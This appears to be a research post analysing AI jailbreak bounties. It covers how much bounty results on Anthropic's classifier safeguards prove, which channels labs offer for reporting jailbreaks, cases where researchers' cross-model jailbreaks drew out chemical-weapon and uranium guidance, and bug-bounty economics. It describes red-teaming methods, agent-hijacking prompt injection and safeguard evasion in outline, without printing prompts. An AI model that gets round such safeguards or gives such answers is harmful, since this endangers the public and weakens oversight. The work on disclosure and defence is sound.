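Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of work on the production version of this design, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust they evaluated. The counts alone only weakly support that claim. Testers of the May 2025 system found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. If the production version had been just as vulnerable, testers would still have found none in its 198,000 queries about a third of the time.

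The two-stage version before it had a statistically stronger result. With 569,000 queries, there was only about a 4% chance of finding no universal jailbreak if the system was as weak as the one from May 2025. Yet experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. More queries from the same bounty hunters might never have found them.

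### The Fable 5 bounty

The Fable 5 bounty covered hacking rather than CBRN weapons, and most of it tested a different model. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a public contest in which people attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. By June 5, four days before the launch, they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took "on the order of 1,000 hours". They found no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones, both for simpler tasks that defenders also perform.

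Only a private contest targeted Fable 5, and its 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreak of any kind. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours these took. At the public contest's pace of 100 attempts an hour, they would have taken 20 hours, though private submissions may well have taken longer. Even so, the "1,000 hours" is mainly evidence about a different model's safeguards.

Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier Opus models could usually complete, so a failure would normally mean the safeguards had held. Success meant getting the guarded model to do the key intellectual work itself. A universal jailbreak had to unblock most or all of the tasks, but Anthropic does not say how many there were.

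### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, and that each hour is independent of the others. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then

e^(−*rT*)

The probability of finding no universal jailbreak falls to 5% when *rT*, the discovery rate multiplied by the hours of testing, is about 3. For a 1,000-hour trial, that means a rate of about 3 per 1,000 hours. At any higher rate, the trial would have found at least one universal jailbreak more than 95% of the time.

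So the result is good evidence that testers like these would break the system less than once every hundred hours on average, but it is still compatible with one break every 333 hours. At that rate, 100,000 hours of attack would yield about 300 successes. A popular model could plausibly face that much effort, since it takes only 10,000 people spending ten hours each.

The 300 is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. It can include repeated uses of the same technique, and it assumes the lab fixes nothing along the way. But one published jailbreak may be enough for every attacker until the lab blocks it. To show with the same confidence that a success takes at least 100,000 hours on average, Anthropic would need about 300,000 hours of testing without a success, or 300 times the hours spent in the Fable 5 bounty.

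### When an hour of testing is not like an hour of attack

The calculation treats every tester as equally skilled. If only 100 of the 1,000 hours came from people good enough to have a real chance, the upper bound for those people is 3 per 100 hours, so one of them might need only 33 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has not said how skilled its testers were. AISI's specialists, who tested Fable 5 separately, took a few hours to get answers to individual hacking questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably complete long tasks by launch.

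Testers may also be less motivated than attackers. The 2024 bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour of work, and testers earned their reward once an answer reached half the unguarded model's score. Many of the best reports exploited the grader instead of the safeguards, for example with answers that scored points because they were very long. In the private Fable 5 contest, Anthropic switched to hourly pay, partly to keep testers engaged with such a difficult task. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak might also keep or sell it instead of reporting it.

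The total hours spent on a bounty don't show how long each person kept trying. If a jailbreak takes 50 hours of sustained work, 1,000 people who each try for an hour will probably all fail, while 20 people who each spend 50 hours might find several. The private Fable 5 contest was short, but an attacker with a serious purpose can continue for months.

The success rate may also rise as people learn from their failures and from each other. Participants in Fable 5's bounty could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and they had no direct programming access for large automated attacks. Anthropic lists both limits, which slowed learning, as reasons for caution. Other trials made learning easier than it would be in real life. Entrants in the 2025 challenge could ask an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and on the sixth question each successful entrant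 needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback. A real attacker would instead have to test the dangerous instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Normally, it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and patch what it found.

### How strict is "universal"?

The stricter the definition of a universal jailbreak, the more likely a bounty is to find none. Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage classifiers, but five attacks worked on at least six of the eight questions. One attack did so against the production version. Six out of eight is 75%, about the level at which FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the all-or-nothing goal of the first trial, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

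Anthropic set the strict goal because building a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their best participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But someone who already knows most of the process may need help with only two steps, and would have a 36% chance of getting both answers.

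The questions also varied widely in difficulty. In the 2024 bounty, more than 30 reports passed the easiest question and only four passed the hardest. A partial jailbreak is therefore much more dangerous if it covers the steps where attackers usually get stuck. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that treats breadth as a matter of degree. For Fable 5.1, the company reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", which is a different claim from having found no universal one.

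### Do the trials show rising costs for attackers?

These trials can be useful even if a lab's safeguards are breakable. Anthropic said at launch that it expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and that it would respond quickly to any public universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report makes the fullest case for this approach. Before the classifiers, almost anyone could find a working universal jailbreak online. Afterwards, even skilled people needed days of work, and the company could often retrain a classifier within hours and deploy it within days. In one test, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of the 2024 bounty, and the success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. The company expected strong, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available no more than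 one day in every five to ten, so a novice who needs dozens of answers over several weeks would keep losing access to them.

This argument is good against casual misuse of public jailbreaks, but weaker against someone who finds a jailbreak and keeps it private, because the lab may not know what to fix. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because bounty hunters and others would probably find the same jailbreak first.

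Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. This loss of ability is unreliable protection, however, since the best jailbreak OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 barely affected the model's hacking ability.

Discovery times are hard to interpret. Successful entrants in the 2025 challenge took 50 hours on average, but that excludes everyone who failed. Across all participants, it took about 3,700 hours to produce one universal jailbreak. A talented attacker would need something closer to 50 hours, and an average crowd something closer to 3,700. Discovery time rose from 27 hours to 100 after the classifier redesign, but the later figure comes from a single jailbreak, so the rise doesn't establish a trend.

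The most convincing evidence that jailbreaking is getting harder comes from running the same attacker against several systems. Anthropic did this with an automated attacker that could retry from an earlier point after a block. With each model's default safeguards on, it completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks on Opus 4.7, 57% on Opus 4.8 and 5% on Fable 5. The attacker could clearly do the tasks, so its low score on Fable 5 is much stronger evidence that the safeguards work than a bounty where participants of unknown ability find nothing. A bounty could make the same comparison by having participants also attack an older system with known universal jailbreaks.

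Outsiders could judge future results much better if labs also published:

- the number of participants, their experience and how many hours each one spent, including those who failed
- the exact model and safeguards they attacked, and the tools and feedback they had
- how many tasks each of the best attacks completed, and how well the model still performed
- when each success came, and what the lab changed during the trial
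- the total paid, and how many ordinary requests the same safeguards blocked

For the Fable 5 bounty, Anthropic disclosed the target, the main restrictions on testers and the two narrow successes. It did not say how many people took part or how the hours were divided among them, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone worked on the problem for as long as the winners of the 2025 challenge did.

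## Where can an outsider report a jailbreak, and what does each lab pay?

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only frontier developers that pay outsiders for jailbreaks. Both want universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological weapons. Anthropic also takes unpaid reports on other subjects. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that no other frontier developer offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

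The table lists the channels at the two companies that take jailbreak reports. Neither company has announced a closing date for any of them.

| Channel | What counts | What doesn't | Who can take part | Top reward | NDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks, other weapons, ordinary software flaws | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Yes |
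| Anthropic's public form | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks, other weapons | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme | Jailbreaks that unlock hacking help | Leaked system prompts, fraud without malware | Anyone | Unpaid | No |
| Anthropic's email address for model safety | Jailbreaks and other safety problems | Nothing specified | Anyone | Unpaid | None mentioned |
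| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Models older than GPT-5.6 | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Yes |

### Anthropic's four channels

Anthropic runs its biology bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties for other businesses, under the terms in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Researchers can apply at any time. Those accepted receive a list of harmful biology questions and free access to the company's latest guarded model. Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers from the model, which it judges at its sole discretion using an internal rubric.

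Participants may say that they take part, but they need Anthropic's permission to discuss any jailbreak, even one it has fixed. Anthropic may keep and publish whatever they submit.

Anthropic's bounty has become narrower as the reward has grown. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as CBRN weapons, and in May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for much the same scope. The current programme covers only biology, as does OpenAI's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both as CBRN bounties, which is broader than either company's own terms. Under those terms, a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons would earn nothing unless it also worked on the biology questions. Labs don't protect every area equally, as FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 showed, so a jailbreak could well work for chemical weapons and fail for biology.

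People who can't or won't join the bounty can still report a universal biology jailbreak to Anthropic through its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* form, which is open to anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go too far, at least for biology at Anthropic, when they say that such a researcher has nowhere to safely disclose a CBRN jailbreak directly to developers. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, when Anthropic launched a form of this kind in May 2025, it gave a specific test question and promised to be in touch within seven days if a submission worked. But Anthropic doesn't say on the form when the finder may publish, so a cautious researcher could still reasonably doubt that it is safe to use.

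The easiest channel to overlook is an email address in the rules of Anthropic's ordinary security bounty. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from that bounty but asks people who find them to email enough detail to replicate the problem. It promises to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days, but it is unclear whether this covers jailbreak reports.

### Why is the cyber channel so much more open?

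Anthropic set up its Fable 5 cyber programme after the US government restricted access to the model in June 2026. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay finders. They can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other companies whose models have the same weakness.

Anthropic is mainly interested in jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to do work its classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic's account of those safeguards lists ransomware, other malware, data theft and sabotage of physical systems such as power and water. Anthropic also blocks some legitimate security work, such as developing exploits, until it has better ways to tell who is asking. A technique that only makes Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions the developer gives it, doesn't count, because Anthropic publishes those instructions. The cyber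 classifiers don't cover scams without malware, cheating in computer games or the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, although other classifiers block some of them. A jailbreak that helped only with fraud would therefore fit neither the biology bounty nor the cyber programme, and its finder would have to report it through the email address.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risk does, and the timing fits their explanation. The suspension of Fable 5 gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks, and nothing comparable has happened in biology.

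There is also a reasonable case for more secrecy in biology. Defenders can patch a software flaw after someone reveals it, but they can't similarly protect people from a newly published recipe for a biological weapon. That justifies hiding the harmful answers, and perhaps the exact prompts, but it is a poor reason to stop a researcher from saying that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic has fixed it.

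Anthropic gives other companies a deadline before it discloses flaws it has found, but its biology bounty has no such deadline. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the deadline for companies from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers security flaws, Anthropic also asks anyone who finds a flaw that affects several AI services to report it separately to each one. A member of the biology bounty would need Anthropic's consent to do that with a jailbreak.

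### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak. To qualify, a single prompt had to get answers to all five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The program covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and applications were due to close in June.

OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme on July 9 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, and the bounty has applied to GPT-5.6 since then. OpenAI says it will tell participants about later changes. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial successes but doesn't promise to.

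The company also has a public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, and despite the name it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) wants reports of other AI failures, such as:

- hidden text that hijacks another person's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful
- agents that carry out forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale
- answers that reveal OpenAI's proprietary information
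- ways to evade account bans or the controls on automated use

Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, puts the top reward at $7,500. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a clear, separate fix. A researcher could submit a dangerous jailbreak on that basis, but couldn't count on OpenAI accepting it.

OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks agents to work at least half the time. This excludes some attacks that could do a lot of damage. If a hidden instruction hijacks one agent in twenty and 10,000 agents read it, the attacker will control about 500 of them. But the rule makes reports much easier to check. An attack that works half the time has only about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, so a few attempts will usually confirm it. If an attack works one time in twenty, a reviewer who tries it 20 times still has a 36% chance of seeing it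 fail every time. A better rule might set a lower threshold when the finder supplies records of many attempts. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, OpenAI's detailed rules leave some room for this by accepting less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was no fluke.

According to the same post, written during the GPT-5.5 bounty, OpenAI had rewarded only six reports under the Safety Bug Bounty. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people may have known about the programme or that OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

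OpenAI pays the most for ordinary security flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company increased these rewards in November 2026. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for well-written reports and for loyal researchers can bring the total to $172,000.

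The best security finding can earn more than three times as much as a universal biology jailbreak, although the base reward for a typical critical flaw is lower than the Bio Bounty's $50,000. Researchers can report a security flaw without first being accepted into a private programme, and one good flaw is enough to earn a reward. The Bio Bounty pays its full reward only for a jailbreak that defeats the whole challenge.

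None of the three is meant for cyber jailbreaks, even though AISI found universal ones in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing. OpenAI invites reports of vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws on its general disclosure page but doesn't mention jailbreaks there. An outsider who found a jailbreak like AISI's would have no obvious place to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want OpenAI and other companies to copy Anthropic's cyber programme.

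### The developers that exclude jailbreaks

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks and harmful answers from their programmes for reporting flaws. The Chinese developers may not have had comparable programmes. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no bounty for universal jailbreaks at DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, now Z.ai.

| Developer | What its bounty covers | Where a jailbreak report can go |
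|---|---|---|
| Google | Harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of user data, model theft and attacks on other users, for up to $20,000 | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract training data | No dedicated channel |
| SpaceXAI | Conventional security flaws | An email address for safety problems |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | No jailbreak bounty in July 2025 | No dedicated channel |

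Google's bounty is the broadest of these. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the reward depends on the product's importance and the kind of failure. Making an AI system in Google Search act against its user earns more than a similar attack on NotebookLM, a research tool. Google also pays for attacks that steal the confidential numbers that make up a model. It pays nothing when a user gets the model to break its content rules, even if the answer is dangerous.

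These companies reward outsiders for protecting users and the company from attackers, but not for protecting other people from malicious users.

### Is Google right that jailbreaks don't suit a bounty?

Google objects that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". OpenAI once took a similar view. When it launched its first bug bounty in 2023, it said that model safety problems were not separate, directly fixable bugs (TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). It still provided a form for reporting them.

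Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. Anthropic's fix for the technique behind the Fable 5 suspension supports their claim.

But Google is right that a lab can quickly block a reported technique without removing the weakness that made it possible. Such blocks often inconvenience innocent users.

This could justify paying less for jailbreaks than for software bugs, or paying only for universal ones, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but it doesn't justify having no channel for reporting them. A long research project needs examples of failures, and a lab that can't fix a problem straight away can still watch for people exploiting it. A lab can also run a disclosure programme without paying for reports, as Anthropic does with its cyber channel.

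Google relies instead on reporting tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but Google sends no acknowledgement and the user can't find out what happened to the report. The other tool is a form for reporting unlawful content, on which Google warns that it may not act. Both tools are for complaints about a particular answer and have no place to explain the method that produced it, which Google would need to know to prevent similar answers.

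### What happened to Barton-Cooper's reports

The jailbreak that Barton-Cooper found in September 2025 worked on several companies' models. Each company had its own rules, and no single report would have reached them all.

In October he wrote to the safety address that SpaceXAI gives for reporting model problems. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

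He and Gleave say they have had to contact people they know on the relevant teams to get attention for a finding. This worked for them because both have jobs in AI safety. A student or hobbyist with the same jailbreak would probably not know whom to call. Even Gleave, whose organisation, FAR.AI, tests unreleased models for several labs, describes mixed results. Labs listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how serious its findings are, decide when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

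Barton-Cooper's later tests of 23 models suggest which developers dealt with the weakness. The newest models he tested from Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI resisted the jailbreak almost completely, and Moonshot AI's resisted it much better than its predecessor did. Google's and DeepSeek's models all remained vulnerable to some degree.

These results show which models resist the technique but don't explain why. Anthropic and Meta may have been strengthening their safeguards anyway, and a developer could have learned about it from someone else.

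SpaceXAI may have used the report without ever answering it. When a company doesn't reply, the finder can't tell whether the jailbreak has become safe to discuss, and the company misses the chance to ask him follow-up questions or have him run further tests. FAR.AI later found hundreds of other universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, and Barton-Cooper might have helped SpaceXAI find some of them if someone there had written back.

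### Reporting through a third party

An outsider can also report a jailbreak through an intermediary such as CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC has published a notice about two jailbreaks that each worked on several companies' AI services with exactly the same wording. One of them, which its finder named Inception, affected eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Meta and Mistral. For some of these companies, such as DeepSeek, an intermediary may work better than writing to the company directly.

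A public notice tells customers about the problem and makes it harder for a company to claim ignorance, but CERT/CC can't force anyone to fix it. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item from December, a researcher who worked with staff from the Carnegie Mellon centre says Inception still works on Claude. He had found seven jailbreaks that got language models to give dangerous information, from Molotov cocktail recipes to advice on enriching uranium for weapons. He reported the two that worked on Claude to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. When he later tried Inception again with the same prompts, Claude complied, and he says the company didn't answer his emails about it.

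This is one researcher's account, and part of it may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic may have blocked the jailbreak in the models of the time and let it return in a newer one. Or it may have closed the report because it didn't think the answers were dangerous enough to need a fix. In either case, the researcher learned very little from the word "resolved". Molotov cocktails and uranium are outside both the biology bounty and the cyber programme, so someone who found this kind of jailbreak would depend on the general email address.

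0DIN runs a commercial alternative, a bug bounty for jailbreaks and other flaws in any company's models. After the Fable 5 suspension, 0DIN said it had collected 11 jailbreaks for the model before the famous one became public. 0DIN has an interest in making its collection look impressive, and the count doesn't measure how dangerous the jailbreaks were. But if the figure is right, some researchers prefer to take their findings to a buyer that covers the whole industry.

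### How outside raters judge the labs

In its Summer 2026 Safety Index, FLI graded companies on risk assessment, a category that includes their approach to responsible disclosure and bug bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. FLI associates a C+ with uneven testing and "little external input".

These grades are a poor guide to which companies welcome jailbreak reports. Google has the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, although it excludes jailbreaks and the other two pay for them. Google presumably scored better on other parts of the category, which also covers how well companies test for dangerous abilities. A rating of the reporting channels alone would be more useful to outsiders. Raters could send each company a harmless test report, then record whether a person replied, how long the reply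 took and whether the company explained its decision.

In FLI's July 2025 comparison, which listed bounties for universal jailbreaks separately, Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to offer one. OpenAI now offers one too, while Google and Meta still exclude jailbreaks from their bounty programs. SpaceXAI had no bounty program then and has one now, but it excludes model problems.

### Do labs avoid reports because they fear being sued?

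Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore jailbreak reports partly for legal reasons. If someone uses a model to cause harm, the victims might sue the developer for negligence (failing to take reasonable care), and evidence that the developer knew about the danger would help their case. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that this could discourage developers from documenting risks, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A lab might therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report.

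Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite SB 3444 as evidence that labs worry about liability. The bill would limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. OpenAI testified in support of it in April 2026 but withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start.

The worry about liability is probably real, but it doesn't explain the labs' behaviour well. OpenAI has the clearest record of seeking protection from lawsuits, yet it is one of the two companies that pay people to send them evidence of dangerous failures. It opened its GPT-5.5 biology bounty in the same month that it testified for the bill, and by July it had doubled the reward and made the programme permanent. Its published system cards, which a plaintiff could read, also describe jailbreaks that its own staff and AISI found.

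Ignoring a report also gives a company little legal protection. The scholars were concerned with records that a company chooses to create, but an outsider's report already exists before the company decides how to respond. Barton-Cooper still has his screenshots, and SpaceXAI's automated reply suggests that his message arrived. If a similar jailbreak later contributed to an attack, a court might well judge a company more harshly for ignoring a detailed warning than for investigating it and trying to fix the problem.

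Customers whose data is stolen can sue a company that knew about a security flaw in its software and didn't fix it. Google and OpenAI still pay for reports of such flaws, and OpenAI has just raised its rewards. If they mainly wanted to avoid written evidence of danger, they would have reason to discourage these reports too.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. A lab may be happy to receive a jailbreak but reluctant to put in writing how serious it is. That reluctance would explain private grading rubrics, vague replies and NDAs better than it would explain the lack of a reporting inbox. But concern for the company's reputation or a wish to keep dangerous methods secret would lead to the same behaviour.

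There are also more ordinary reasons to exclude jailbreaks. Anyone with an account can produce one, so an open channel may attract thousands of reports about rude language or facts that are easy to find with a search engine, both of which OpenAI expressly excludes. An expert has to check the serious reports. Google's stated reason is that fixes take long-term work. SpaceXAI may have had too few safety staff to answer their mail.

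Lawsuits could provide better evidence if they make internal emails about unanswered reports public. Researchers could also study what companies do after a state limits liability for AI developers. If companies there then open new reporting channels and similar companies elsewhere don't, fear of lawsuits was probably what kept the companies in that state from opening them earlier.

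## How does money steer what gets found?

Higher rewards bring in few extra reports overall, but they seem to draw skilled people towards the flaws that pay best. The evidence comes from software bug bounties, because jailbreak bounties have made too few payments to estimate these effects.

### Who pays and who earns

HackerOne's customers paid hunters $89.1 million between July 2025 and June 2026, according to HackerOne (2026), about 10% more than the year before. They received 92,194 valid reports, so they paid about $970 per report. The average bounty is a little higher because some valid reports earn nothing. In the year to June 2025, the average bounty was $1,090, according to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*.

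Fewer public figures are available for Bugcrowd, another large platform. Its average payouts for critical flaws rose by 32%, according to TechNadu's *Hardware and Network Vulnerability Exploits Surge, Bugcrowd Report Says*. The record of one customer, the security company Sophos, gives a better idea of ordinary payments. Since December 2017, Sophos has received 7,091 submissions through its public Bugcrowd programme and paid for 1,343 of them, at about $450 each. Both platforms sell bounty programmes, so they have reason to present the market as large and growing.

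A few programmes and hunters account for much of the money. HackerOne's 100 largest programmes paid $51 million of the $81 million total in the year to June 2025, while the average active programme paid almost $42,000, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*. Red Hot Cyber reports that the top 100 hunters earned $31.8 million but doesn't give the period. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites an older finding that the top 7% of hunters submitted nearly 40% of valid reports. Most hunters worked part time, and 27% were full-time students.

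Reports of AI flaws have grown quickly from a small base. Valid reports to HackerOne rose 210% in the year to June 2025. Customers paid just over $2.1 million for them, according to SecurityBrief, which is less than 3% of all payouts. HackerOne now puts growth over two years at 222%. If it counted the same way both times, the number rose by only about 4% in the second year. Leaks of system prompts, which Anthropic's cyber programme excludes, grew fastest among the types HackerOne highlights, at 557% over two years.

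### What does a higher reward buy?

Economists measure how reports respond to rewards as an elasticity, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in the reward. An elasticity of 0.2 means a 10% higher reward brings 2% more reports. Sridhar and Ng estimated it across HackerOne's programmes. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google, estimated it for Google. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied how hunters move between programmes.

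| Study | Data | Method | Main estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sridhar and Ng | Over 3,800 monthly records from HackerOne programmes, 2014–2020 | Regression, with corrections for new programmes and slow fixes | Elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 957 bugs from 487 hunters, 2023–2024 | Comparison before and after Google raised rewards in July 2024 | Elasticity of 0.21 for all bugs, 7.24 for the top tier |
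| Maillart and colleagues | 35 public HackerOne programmes, to February 2016 | Curve fitting and ordinary regression | Discoveries fall by about a quarter each time a programme's age doubles |

The two elasticities for all bugs agree closely, but Google's results varied widely by type of report. Google roughly tripled its maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems, from $31,337 to $101,010, and monthly reports of these flaws rose by three, from well under one. The elasticity for these flaws was 7.24, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few of them (95% range 2.2 to 32). The elasticity was 1.34 for reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good, and only 0.24 for bugs they rated high or critical in severity. The money clearly moved effort towards the systems Google had singled out, but there is weaker evidence that it led to more reports of severe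 bugs in general.

Some of that effort came from other parts of the programme. The share of bugs in Google's third-highest tier fell by about half, and hunters who already worked on Google's products found more top-tier bugs. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional hunters go where the rewards are higher, while "incidental" finders come across a bug as they use a product and report it if the payment makes reporting worth the effort. Raising the reward further has little effect on these incidental finders.

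Sridhar and Ng probably underestimate the response to money, as they acknowledge, because they could not account for how severe each bug was. Their corrections also cover other variables but not the rewards. If programmes raise rewards when they receive fewer reports, higher pay will look less effective than it is. Ng worked at HackerOne, which could attract customers by citing the finding that companies with small budgets still benefit from bounties.

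### Old programmes and new hunters

Bounty programmes tend to receive fewer valid reports as they age. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, a large gap when the median programme received four. Maillart and colleagues found that after each discovery in a programme, a hunter's chance of finding another bug fell faster than the rewards rose, which gave hunters a financial reason to move on.

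New programmes may speed up this decline. In Maillart and colleagues' data, each launch coincided with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at every existing programme. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect from new programmes. Sridhar's earlier thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, contradicts the later paper on both points. It found that new programmes did take reports from existing ones and that there was no clear decline with age. The low elasticity for all bugs is a more reliable finding because it appears in the thesis, the later paper and Google's data.

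New hunters help because each person finds only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. In Maillart and colleagues' data, doubling the number of hunters went with slightly more than double the bugs, though hunters may also choose programmes where bugs are plentiful. Extra hunters also duplicate each other's work. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes research finding that the influx of hunters during the COVID-19 pandemic produced a disproportionate rise in duplicate reports. Since programmes usually pay only the first finder, each hunter could then expect to earn less.

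Jailbreak bounties may change differently over time, because hunters get a partly new target whenever a lab releases a new model or replaces its classifiers. Maillart and colleagues recommend publicising major software changes and recruiting new people, instead of working harder to keep successful hunters. For a lab with an invitation-only bounty, that would mean inviting some new participants with each major model.

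### Is a large prize worth chasing?

Suppose that a hunter has a 2% chance of winning $50,000 and expects to spend 100 hours trying. These numbers are invented. Her expected earnings are

0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000

or $10 an hour. Ten such attempts would take about half a working year and still leave her with an 82% chance of earning nothing. If the lab pays only the first finder, and someone else beats her to it half the time, her expected pay falls to $5 an hour. A consultant who normally charges $100 an hour would need a 20% chance of winning just to match that income.

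Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 paid about $15 per hour of work, close to the invented figure, and most participants won nothing.

An all-or-nothing prize mostly attracts people with unusually good odds of winning or other reasons to take part, such as curiosity, reputation or concern about the danger. It is a much better offer to someone who already has a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper built his in two or three hours while working on something else. Someone in that position mainly has to test the jailbreak and write it up, and a large prize can easily make that worthwhile. A private bounty that requires an application and an NDA is a bad way to buy such accidental discoveries.

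### Partial prizes, retainers and contests

Partial prizes make hunters less likely to earn nothing. For the same expected cost, the lab in the example could offer $25,000 for full success and $2,500 for a partial success that the hunter has a further 20% chance of achieving. She would still expect $10 an hour, but her chance of earning nothing in ten attempts would fall from 82% to 8%. The lab would have more reports to check, and some hunters might settle for the smaller prize. But the lab would also learn about weaknesses that go unreported in an all-or-nothing contest.

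Anthropic has tied part of its bounty to how many detailed answers a jailbreak produces. Cunningham and colleagues describe a reward that grew by 5%, compounded, for each answer with at least 75% of the detail an unguarded model would give, up to a limit of $35,000. Eight such answers would raise the reward by 48%, within that limit. This gives bounty hunters a reason to improve a jailbreak after they find it.

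A retainer pays trusted hunters for regular work whether or not they find anything. HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that the best hunters respond most to money, since they have the most alternatives. Google has paid some of them high retainers with bonuses for results. In December 2024 it offered a large grant to a small group of top hunters, which drew their attention away from its regular programme. This is good evidence that guaranteed money can redirect the most skilled people. But a retained hunter is more like a contractor, and a lab that relies on a fixed group loses some of the variety that makes outsiders useful. Companies that can't afford retainers can still recruit hunters who are building a strong reputation, which takes at least two or three years, according to Mårten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive.

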